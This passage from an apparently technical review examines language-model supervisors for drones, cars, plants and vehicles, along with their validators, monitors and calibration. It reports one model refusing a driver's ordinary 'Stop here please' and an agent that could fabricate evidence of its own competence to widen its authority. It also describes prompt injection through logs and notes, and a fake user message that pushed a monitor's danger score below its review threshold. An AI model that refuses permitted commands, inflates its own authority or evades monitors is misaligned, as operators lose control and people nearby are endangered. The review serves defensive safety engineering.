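and raises an alarm when *S* passes a limit. Suppose the allowance is 1 m, the limit is 15 m and the drone checks five times a second. An attack that keeps the residual at 1.2 m adds 0.2 m per check and sets off the alarm after about 15 seconds, although no single reading is alarming. An attacker who keeps the residual below 1 m is never caught, but can push the drone off course only slowly.

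*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes a more cautious method, in which software cross-checks past measurements to work out which current states are plausible, given that some sensors may be under attack, rather than settling on one position. A safety filter then restricts the drone's commands based on those states. The theory is for linear systems, and the paper applies it to drones through a simplified model.

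### Flying without the suspect sensor

After the supervisor rejects a sensor, it can estimate the state without it, but only for a limited time. *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (2019) uses the term "escape time" for the period in which the estimation error stays tolerable with high confidence. If the delivery drone navigates by its accelerometers alone and they have a constant error of 0.05 m/s², its position error after *t* seconds is ½ × 0.05 × *t*² metres. The error reaches 10 m after 20 seconds, when the drone has flown 300 m.

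Dash and colleagues built a recovery system, DeLorean, that removes only the sensors it suspects:

1. During normal operation, the software stores the vehicle's estimated states in consecutive windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds.
2. When a separate detector raises an alarm, the software looks at how fast each quantity, such as position or heading, has been changing. It suspects the matching sensor if two recent changes in a row are both abnormally large.
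3. It discards the current window, which the attack may have corrupted, and goes back to the previous one. From there, it uses a model of the vehicle and its commands to calculate what the suspect sensors should now read.
4. It combines these values with live readings from the other sensors, and a recovery controller steers by the result.

The windows are that long because a slow attack on GPS could go unnoticed for 15 to 18 seconds. If an attack stayed hidden for longer, the stored states would be false too.

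In simulation, the researchers compared DeLorean with a method that discards every sensor after an alarm. A mission succeeded if the vehicle finished within 10 m of its destination without crashing or getting stuck.

| Sensor types attacked, of five | DeLorean | Discarding every sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 100% | 84% |
| 3 | 100% | 84% |
| 4 | 88% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% |

When all five sensors are under attack, the two methods perform the same because DeLorean has no good sensor left to keep. On four real vehicles, DeLorean succeeded in 92.5% of missions on average, with no crashes. When the researchers falsified a real drone's GPS and accelerometer readings during take-off, the method that discards all sensor readings made it climb to 18 m instead of 10 m. DeLorean, which still used the remaining sensors, kept the drone within 1.5 m of its planned path.

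DeLorean also reduced needless recoveries. In 20 simulated missions with wind but no attack, it wrongly flagged a sensor in 5%, compared with 15% to 20% for three other methods. However, it uses an estimated 14% to 22% more battery power.

Each attack hit every copy of a sensor type, which made the test harsh, but in other ways it was easier than a real attack. The researchers changed the readings in software instead of broadcasting false signals, left out obstacles, and assumed that the vehicle started in a safe area and that the attacker could reach only 200 m. Wide-area jamming could outlast the escape time.

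### A changed explanation as an alarm

If a model explains its decisions, another possible check is whether its explanation stays the same when its camera images get worse. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this on Alpamayo R1, a driving model that turns camera images into a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a short written reason for it. They ran the model on 1,996 driving scenes with clean images, then again with added noise, fog, darkness or glare.

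The alarm sounded if even one word of the explanation changed. A case counted as unsafe if the path moved by more than 5 m. The distance formula appears to combine all 64 points on the path, in which case shifting each point by about 0.6 m would be enough. On average, the path moved 21.8 m when the explanation changed and 4.1 m when it didn't.

| Image noise | Unsafe cases | Unsafe cases caught | False alarms in safe cases | AUROC |
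|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 0.873 |
| Moderate | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% | 0.744 |
| Heavy | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% | 0.717 |
| Severe | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.681 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The alarm therefore worked best when there was least to detect. Under severe noise it missed more than a third of the unsafe cases, because the path could change while the explanation stayed the same. When the explanation didn't change, the path still moved 8.6 m on average. The researchers suspect that when the images carry little information, the part of the model that generates text uses common phrases, while the part that plans the path still depends on the damaged images. The model's statements that the road was clear were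 about equally confident whether the images were clean or corrupted.

The researchers also report that at least 79% of alarms were correct in every condition. This makes the alarm look more useful than it was under severe noise, where 85% of alarms were correct but an alarm that always sounded would have been correct 71% of the time.

A car couldn't use this alarm as tested, because the alarm needs a clean version of each image for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one frame to the next, or training a small program to predict bad paths from the explanation, but they haven't tested either. The model also took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre processor, long enough for a car at 20 m/s to travel 160 to 300 m.

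### Alarming words

Language models that monitor text can react to the wording instead of the danger. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,139 written accounts of a software agent at work in settings such as laboratories, kitchens and payment systems. The models read each account step by step and decided when to interrupt. The right time was after the first sign of danger but before the step that made harm unavoidable.

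On average, the models interrupted too early in 46.6% of the accounts and too late in only 0.4%. The best, GPT-4o, interrupted at the right time and named the right danger in 40.7%. (GPT-4o had also written the first version of the answer key, which may have helped it, although people then checked the labels.)

Sun and colleagues then replaced words such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones and ran some of the models again. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped at the right time in 115 accounts where it had previously stopped too early. Three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, improved in only 25 to 27 accounts each.

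Sun and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models depend more on alarming words, but the test supports a narrower conclusion. Gemini's 115 early stops disappeared when the alarming words were replaced, so those words had probably triggered them. Most of the open-weight models' early stops didn't become well-timed ones, so something other than the replaced words may have caused them.

The individual cases are better evidence about the smaller models. Some stopped harmless payments as soon as they read words about payment. They also missed an overheating autoclave, a pressurised steriliser, when the account included rising pressure and the sound of expanding metal but no obvious danger words. A supervisor with this weakness could enter safe mode because the words "fire drill" appear in a log, then keep operating through a real fault that an operator described calmly.

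### Refusals, delays and missing words

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested a system that turns a driver's spoken commands into driving actions. They gave the same 30 commands to each of four models. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. One refusal in 30 is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17% (at 95% confidence), so the test shows that a refusal can happen but not how often.

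The delay from speech to action averaged 3 to 4 seconds with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and never exceeded 5.3 seconds with either. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the model's part of the delay alone averaged 17.5 seconds and once reached 103 seconds.

The speech recogniser was another source of false evidence. In the Claude Opus 4.5 run, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane, but the recogniser returned an empty text. The system still selected a change to the left lane. A rule against acting on empty text would have prevented this.

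### Instructions hidden in logs, signs and notes

A language-model supervisor usually receives its instructions, the sensor summary and any documents as one stretch of text. Unlike a conventional program, it has no firm boundary between commands and data, so it may follow a sentence in the data as if its designers had written it. Deliberately exploiting this is called prompt injection. Feakins and colleagues list it among the risks to language models in cars but didn't test it.

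Text can also mislead a model by accident. Suppose a technician writes in the delivery drone's log that alarms from receiver 2 should be ignored until it is replaced. A month later the receiver has been replaced, but a model that reads the log might still ignore its alarms. A sign in view of the camera or an operator's note could also mislead the model. Misleading text could as easily lead the model to land as to continue.

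One defence is to use typed fields, which accept only one kind of value. A pressure field that accepts only numbers cannot hold a written instruction. The number can still be false, and strict fields also exclude the notes that make a language model useful, such as the loading record that explained the swinging parcel. Provenance labels would keep those notes and record who wrote each one, when, and for what purpose. A label inside the prompt is only more text, so a separate program would have to enforce a rule such as "no note may cancel an alarm". For supervisors of machines, typed fields and provenance labels are still proposals, and there are no measurements here of how well they stop hidden instructions.

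There is more evidence for limiting the model to a closed list of actions, but only as a safeguard against errors that don't involve deception. In the Tennessee Eastman tests, a short list ruled out invented actions. Misleading text could still make a model choose the wrong action from the list. For example, any drone's list would have to include "land now", which misleading text could trigger at the wrong time.

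Researchers have also tested checks that compare the model's request with the machine's actual state. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, require each request to include how long it stays valid and which plant conditions it assumes, and a separate program rechecks those conditions just before the command goes out. In tests on emulated and physical equipment, a check against a copy of the plant's state always left a gap in which an operator's pause could arrive too late for the check to catch it. Only a check inside the controller that held the original state closed the gap. But the check covers only the conditions listed in the request or added by the operator, so a request based on a misleading note would pass if those conditions were true.

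A monitor can also run where the untrusted software can't alter it. Chen, Feng and colleagues applied Simplex to a drone in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018). They isolated the primary controller from the backup controller and the monitor that chooses between them. The monitor switched controllers if commands stopped arriving or the drone's tilt or heading strayed too far from its target. In indoor flights, the drone recovered when the researchers flooded the primary controller's link to the other two components with data, and again when they shut down the primary controller.

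The same arrangement could protect a drone from a language model that had followed a hidden instruction, if the resulting command disturbed the drone's flight enough for the monitor to detect. The monitor would not detect a smooth flight to the wrong address. It also gets its data from the same sensors as the controllers, so it would need an independent position source to detect a spoofed satellite signal.

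## Accepting or overriding a recommended mode

A recommendation can be bad because a sensor is wrong, a text misled the language model, or the model made an ordinary mistake. The supervisor therefore needs rules for when to accept or override it. Those rules depend mainly on how long the machine can wait and how much harm a needless stop would do, and both differ widely between the seven cases.

| Case | Time to decide | Cost of stopping | Who orders entry and exit | What checks the choice | If no answer comes |
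|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter jets and racing cars | Up to a second or two | An interrupted manoeuvre or a slower lap | The supervisor orders entry. F-16 pilots take back control once the jet is clear. | A forecast of the path, compared with the terrain or the recoverable set | The backup controller takes over |
| Spacecraft | Days in cruise, minutes or less in a flyby or engine burn | A few observations in cruise, possibly the mission in a flyby | Onboard software orders entry, and the ground team orders exit | Fixed limits on entry, engineers' diagnosis on exit | The spacecraft stays in safe mode and keeps listening |
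| Airliners | Seconds to about a minute | An airliner can't stop in the air | Computers hand over when their data conflict, and pilots can take over at any time | Comparison of redundant sensors, then the crew's judgement | Nothing takes over from the crew |
| Driverless cars | 10 seconds for a level 3 driver, under a second in a collision | A blocked road, or injury to someone under the car | The car orders entry. In Autoware, a program that requests a stop must also cancel it. | Onboard diagnostics, sometimes remote staff | A level 3 car stops itself, but some Waymo cars waited in traffic |
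| Drones with AESOP | About 4 seconds | A lost delivery, or a landing in a bad place | The model chooses the fallback and can also cancel the alarm | The planner checks that the drone can reach the site, not that the site is safe | AESOP has no stated rule |
| Underwater vehicles | Minutes, if the vehicle can first reach a safe state | A day at sea in open water, possibly the vehicle under ice | The model orders an abort, and a dropped weight is hard to undo | Mainly the file format in SPAR, the route as well in LASSA | LASSA holds its last valid heading after repeated rejections |
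| Chemical plants | Usually hours | Lost production and a dangerous restart | The model or the interlocks order entry, and operators restart the plant | Fixed checks, often with a simulation | The ordinary control loops keep running |

Software can usually command entry into a mode by itself, but leaving the mode often requires a person. AESOP is more permissive, because a single "continue" from the model cancels the alarm. Designs are weakest in the last column, where no answer arrives, because it is easy to plan only for good and bad answers.

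### The propose-check-retry-fallback loop

The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues sets out a loop for handling a model's recommendations. They wrote it for process plants, but it suits any machine that can wait for a model:

1. The software writes a prompt with the machine's state, the detected fault, the relevant plant documents and the reasons why any earlier proposals failed.
2. The language model proposes an action from a permitted set.
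3. The validator checks the proposal before anything moves.
4. If the proposal passes, the system carries it out. If it fails, the software adds the reason to the prompt and asks again.
5. Once the model has used up its attempts, a fallback that engineers prepared in advance takes over.

The retries work better if the rejection is specific. Vyas and colleagues want it to include the limit, the size of the breach and the actuator involved. In LASSA's lake trial, for example, "turning radius 4 m, minimum 10 m" would show what to change, unlike "rejected" alone.

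They also suggest counting repeated failures of the same kind instead of all failures. A model that breaks the turning limit twice probably won't get it right on the third attempt, but one that corrects the turning radius and then exceeds the speed limit is making progress.

Tests on older models show why some limit on retries is necessary. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave software agents the simple task of calculating an average from a file. In one run, the agent had the right number within a few turns but repeated the same calculation until it reached the 10-turn limit. The seven models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and the researchers had set their randomness to zero, which may have encouraged repetition. But a retry counter is easy to add, so it is worth including even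 if newer models rarely need it.

Time often runs out before the system reaches its limit on attempts. If each answer takes 12 seconds and each check takes 3, a machine that can wait 40 seconds has time for only two attempts.

Some recoveries have two stages, a change of mode and then new settings within that mode. Vyas and colleagues warn that the software has to track which stage the recovery is in. Otherwise the model could mistake a rejected setting for a rejected mode and abandon a good choice.

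### What each kind of check can catch

A validator can check a proposal against a written description of the machine, which Vyas and colleagues call symbolic validation, or simulate what the proposal would do. The system can also monitor the result once it starts carrying out the proposal.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Forbidden moves, invented equipment, the wrong valves for the chosen state | Effects that depend on how the machine moves, heats or fills | Almost nothing, so many retries are affordable |
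| Forward simulation | Settings the machine can't reach, slow recoveries, limits crossed within the simulated period | Faults missing from the simulator, and harm after the simulation ends | Most of the time spent on each attempt, so only a few retries are affordable |
| Monitoring after execution | Any measurable difference between the predicted and actual result | Harm that is too fast or too permanent to correct | Continuous computing, and a reserve of time and control for a second response |

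Suppose deposits have built up in a reactor's cooling system and the cooling valve is already fully open. The model proposes a temperature setpoint of 150 °C. The number is within the permitted range, so it passes the symbolic check. A simulation shows that the reactor would settle at 158 °C, because the valve has no cooling left to give, and the validator rejects the proposal. The model then proposes a lower feed rate, and the simulation predicts 150 °C within an hour. But the deposits are thicker than the simulator assumes, and after 20 minutes the real reactor is 3 degrees hotter than predicted. Only monitoring can detect that. (These temperatures are illustrative.)

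All three checks can pass a proposal that is safe but unnecessary. In one of the practice environments that accompany the tutorial, a mixing unit has a main pump and a bypass. The bypass is necessary if the main pump breaks, but Vyas and colleagues treat switching to it because of a broken sensor as an over-reaction. A table of permitted moves might not prevent this switch.

Engineers also have to decide what the monitor should check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes checking whether the design's assumptions and the safety conditions still hold, and whether the system is approaching a region where it has failed in tests. A steep descent would be such a region for gpt-5.5 in SPAR, so the supervisor could distrust a recommendation to continue there even if nothing else looked wrong.

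#### Why one check isn't enough

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer of checks can make a language-model agent safe, because the information needed for the checks becomes available at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Software can check that the plan respects rest periods before the robot sets off. It needs current data to detect that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, and it can check the robot's actual path and speed only while the robot is moving.

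The argument is about when to check, since one program could run all three checks at the right moments. The layers also don't have to be perfect. If each one works with 99% probability, all three work with at least 97% probability, even if their failures are related.

A supervisor shouldn't combine the checks into a single score, because a good result on one could hide a failure on another. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, tested this on constructed cases where a coding agent tried to write to a file. A weighted score with the paper's published example settings allowed 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. After tuning in hindsight, the score made the same decisions as a rule that every check must pass. Zabolotnii shows that the two agree only when any single failed check blocks the action, which means that good results no longer offset failures in the score.

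Requiring every check to pass still doesn't catch a problem that none of them covers. The strict rule let through 35 of 79 bad actions in a further set of cases, which another company's model wrote without seeing the rules. The Tennessee Eastman validator had a similar gap, because its margin floors didn't cover the stripper level.

### An acceptance procedure

The following procedure combines the loop with the checks. It applies to machines that can wait safely until the deadline in a holding mode, such as hovering or running at a reduced production rate.

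```
choose_mode(deadline):
    enter holding mode
    reason = none
    repeat up to MAX_TRIES times:
        proposal = ask model(current state, reason), wait until deadline
        if deadline reached:             return FALLBACK
        if format is invalid:            reason = "format";      try again
        if move is not in the table:     reason = "transition";  try again
        result = constraint check(proposal, latest readings)
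        if deadline reached:             return FALLBACK
        if result is not PASS:           reason = result;        try again
        return proposal
    return FALLBACK
```

The deadline is the last moment the fallback can still start safely, so it depends on the recoverable set, not on the model's usual response time. A drone with enough battery to hover for 60 seconds and then land must start landing by 60 seconds, even if the model seems close to an answer. At the deadline, the system must interrupt the model or the constraint check if either is still running.

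The quickest checks come first, so that the software doesn't spend seconds simulating a move the table forbids. The constraint check uses the latest readings because the machine's condition may have changed while the model was working. If this check can't produce a result, perhaps because a sensor reading is missing, the procedure treats it as failed. Zabolotnii recommends the same for any mandatory check whose outcome is unknown.

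*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey by Du and Chan, describes designs in which a failed or late call to the model leaves the previous setting in place. This is reasonable if the machine is already in a holding mode, but dangerous if the previous setting was full speed and the call was about an obstacle.

The software should also record every proposal, the result of each check and the action it finally took. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that frequent corrections can hide an unsafe controller if the logs don't separate proposed from executed actions. For example, if a plant stays within its limits for a year because the validator rejected 200 bad proposals, a log of executed actions alone wouldn't show that the model was unreliable.

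A proposal that passes every check here may still be wrong. If the constraint check can't measure how much control a damaged vehicle has left, the supervisor has to estimate how often the model is right.

### How much a "continue" is worth

SPAR's results allow that estimate for one fault. In descent, gpt-5.5 chose to continue in 67% of the trials with a severe shift in mass and 90% of those with a mild one. So "continue" is slightly more likely when the fault is mild, but it is weak evidence. If *q* is the share of faults that are severe, the chance that the fault is severe after the model says "continue" is

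$$P(\text{severe}\mid\text{continue})=\frac{0.67\,q}{0.67\,q+0.90\,(1-q)}.$$

For the delivery drone, a missed switch has a loss of 100 and a needless one has a loss of 5, so the threshold for switching is 4.8%. If half of all faults are severe, the formula gives 43%, and the supervisor should override the model's "continue" and abort. If only 5% are severe, the formula gives 3.8%, and the supervisor should accept "continue".

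In cruise, gpt-5.5 never continued with a severe fault in 30 trials, and it continued in 93% of mild cases. But 30 trials without an error are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 10% (at 95% confidence), and a cautious supervisor would use that figure instead of zero.

| Phase | Share of faults that are severe | Chance of a severe fault after "continue" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
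| Descent | 50% | 43% | Override |
| Descent | 5% | 3.8% | Accept |
| Cruise, assuming a 10% error rate | 50% | 9.7% | Override |
| Cruise, assuming a 10% error rate | 5% | 0.6% | Accept |

The two cruise rows have the same model and the same answer but lead to opposite decisions. To accept "continue" in cruise at even odds, the researchers would need about 63 severe trials in a row without an error. A simulator can readily run that many, so more testing could settle this case. More testing would help in the descent case only if it showed a much lower error rate.

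By the same arithmetic, the model's advice can change the decision in descent only when between about 1.5% and 6.3% of faults are severe. Above that range, the supervisor should abort even if the model recommends continuing. Below it, the supervisor should continue even if the model recommends aborting, because most of those aborts would be needless. Operators would therefore need a good record of how often severe faults occur before they could use the model's recommendation properly.

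These decisions also depend on the expected loss from aborting. Suppose the vehicle is under an ice shelf, where aborting has an expected loss of 80 whether the fault is severe or mild. Aborting is better only if the chance of a severe fault is above 80%. If the chance is 43%, the supervisor should accept a recommendation to continue, even though it should override the same recommendation in open water.

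The percentages also apply to only one version of one model. Vyas and colleagues recommend logging the model's version with each decision and replaying a set of recorded faults whenever the version changes, since a cloud provider may change a model without notice. Error rates need to be measured again for each new version, even if its answers read much like the previous version's.

### Letting the model tighten but not loosen

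Several proposals avoid much of this calculation by letting the model move the machine to a more protective mode by itself but requiring approval to move back. A false alarm then means some lost time or production, while a wrong "all clear" takes effect only if someone else approves it.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for judging language models' advice to plant operators. It lets a model's authority narrow during an episode because the evidence is poor or conditions are abnormal, but a statement in the model's output that a broader action is necessary isn't grounds for widening it. The framework also counts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as proper answers, so a model with poor evidence doesn't have to propose a repair the evidence doesn't support.

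The approval has to come from outside the model, even if the model has a good record. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) explains that an agent that benefits from evidence of its own competence may be able to manufacture that evidence. The paper therefore calls for a ceiling on the agent's authority that no such evidence can raise. Without one, the system can guarantee only what would still hold at the highest level of authority the agent could reach through its own conduct.

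*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, gives a system more autonomy after a long run of operations without an incident, typically hundreds. Autonomy drops automatically after an incident and rises again only after people have found the cause and checked the fix. Three hundred operations without an incident would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the incident rate is below 1% if future operations resemble past ones, but a rare fault may not have occurred in any of them.

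#### Needless aborts

One-way authority works well only if the model is selective. If 5 of 100 faults in SPAR's cruise phase were severe, with the same losses as before, GPT-5.5's observed error rates would give a total loss of about 32, all from needless aborts. Nemotron's would give about 476, because it aborted in 29 of 30 mild cases. Always aborting would give 475.

A supervisor that let nemotron switch to more restrictive modes without approval would therefore gain nothing from the model. The approval step wouldn't help, because it wouldn't apply to an abort or to a drone landing caused by a hidden instruction.

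#### Harmful stops

The rule also assumes that the more protective mode is safer. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that an unnecessary restriction may make a robot freeze mid-task. Cruise's robotaxi was carrying out a protective manoeuvre when it dragged a pedestrian.

A better version of the rule would depend on whether the action is reversible and safe in the current phase. The model wouldn't need approval to slow a vehicle, make a drone hover or cut a plant's production by a quarter, provided engineers had confirmed those actions for the circumstances. Dropping a weight, stopping the motors or shutting down a plant would have to pass the same checks as a return to normal mode. Fixed interlocks would still act at once, since they don't depend on the model.

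#### When nobody can approve the return

When an underwater vehicle is out of contact, no operator can approve its return to normal mode. Engineers can instead have a fixed program approve the return, using hysteresis and a minimum dwell time. This works for a fault the program can measure, such as a low battery that has recovered. If the fault is undiagnosed, the vehicle should stay in the protective mode.

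If a person must approve and doesn't answer in time, Zabolotnii would have the system defer the action or stop, and never treat silence as approval. But deferring can cause problems if the machine has nowhere acceptable to wait. During the power cut, Waymo cars that deferred at dark junctions added to the traffic jam. Zabolotnii also requires the system to confirm that a qualified reviewer can answer before the deadline. This would help here, because if no reviewer could answer in time, a car could use its fallback without first joining a long queue for review.

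### Why stated confidence needs calibration

A model can also output a confidence level with each answer, and a supervisor might accept only answers above a set level. That works if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

With losses of 100 and 5, a supervisor relying on confidence alone would need at least 95.2% confidence to accept "continue". If a model reports 96% but is right only 85% of the time, the supervisor would accept "continue" when it should override it, because the chance that continuing is unsafe is 15%, about three times the 4.8% limit.

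Recent evidence gives little reason to trust models' raw confidence numbers. In the small spacecraft test by de Curtò and colleagues, the models' confidence was almost as high when they were wrong as when they were right.

Misleading text can also change a score. Zabolotnii cites a research system that stopped an agent's action for human review when a language-model monitor rated the action's danger at 3 out of 10 or higher. When the researchers inserted a fake message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and the rating was below the threshold in 12 of 30 runs. A score calibrated on honest inputs may therefore be useless against deliberate deception.

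Calibration also depends on the mix of faults. In SPAR's descents, "continue" from gpt-5.5 would be right 57% of the time if half the faults were severe and 96% of the time if only 5% were severe, so no fixed confidence could be correct in both cases. Engineers therefore have to calibrate on faults like those the machine will encounter, in roughly the same proportions, and recalibrate when those proportions change.

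Misra and colleagues recommend reporting how often the model answers and how often those answers are wrong at each confidence level. An engineer could then see, for example, that accepting only answers with confidence above 0.9 means the model decides 60% of cases and gets 2% of those wrong. They leave to future research whether good calibration also leads a model to hold back safely when its sensor readings are uncertain.

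*Who Improves the Robot?* explains that conformal calibration, a statistical way to calibrate an alarm, can limit false alarms on successful runs but doesn't guarantee that the alarm detects failures or that the response is safe. It also warns against raising the alarm threshold just to reduce interventions, because the number of alarms can then fall even as safety declines.

For these reasons, Zabolotnii proposes an asymmetric rule under which low confidence can reduce a system's autonomy but high confidence never waives a check. This makes overconfidence much less dangerous. An underconfident model can still cause needless switches, so the supervisor still has to count them.

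### Gears and the missing stability proofs

*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) proposes a more formal way to vary an agent's authority. The system has five "execution gears", which act as permissions for individual actions, and a separate layer that governs its overall state. A robot's supervisor could therefore reduce what one agent may do without changing the whole machine's mode. Events trigger a fallback when something goes wrong.

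The paper reports proofs that a single agent executes actions safely, eventually stabilises and always has a fallback. It also reports a guarantee, under stated assumptions, that several agents will not collide. In 10,000 simulated episodes with three robot arms in an assembly cell, the system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline. The fault sizes were based on measurements of real robot arms.

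Separating permissions from modes is useful because it allows smaller steps than a full safe mode. The detection figures are harder to interpret, because a baseline that misses 98% of anomalies is very easy to beat, and a high detection rate is valuable only if false alarms are rare. SPAR's results on diagnosis and decisions also suggest that detecting an anomaly isn't the same as choosing the right gear. The large number of episodes reduces random error but can't correct for any differences between the simulator and a real assembly cell. The work is a preprint that hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

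There is a more general gap in the theory. Du and Chan reviewed language models in control systems and identify the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. They model the language model as a slow supervisor that changes the settings of a fast controller every few seconds or minutes. If the model's setting is wrong by an amount *δ*, and the controller responds smoothly to its settings, the error in the command Δ*u* is limited by

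$$\lVert\Delta u\rVert \le K\lVert\delta\rVert,$$

where *K* measures how sensitive the controller is. Engineers can then treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance, like wind, and ask whether the controller can cope with it. Du and Chan offer this as a template that each design has to prove for itself, not as a theorem.

The template works for small numerical errors, such as a speed limit that is wrong by 1 m/s. It suits a choice of mode poorly because confusing "continue" with "abort" is never a small error. Choosing the wrong mode replaces the whole controller or its goal, so the resulting disturbance may be as large as the machine can produce. The model might also alternate between the two modes on successive calls, since the same prompt can produce different answers.

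Engineers can limit the alternation between modes without analysing the model. A fixed program can require the machine to stay in the protective mode for a minimum dwell time before leaving, while letting it enter that mode at any time. Each round trip involves two switches, so a dwell time of *D* seconds keeps the average time between switches above *D*/2 in the long run. In the earlier example, stability required an average of more than 2.8 seconds, so a dwell time of about 5.6 seconds would be enough regardless of what the model recommended. This method depends on both controllers being stable, and it limits how often the machine switches without ensuring that any particular switch is correct.

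There isn't yet enough operating experience to make up for the missing proofs. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. It classed none as ready for industry to adopt, and only four had reached the pilot stage. No study reported sustained operational use, even though a wrong setting in an office building usually does far less harm than one on an aircraft or in a chemical plant.
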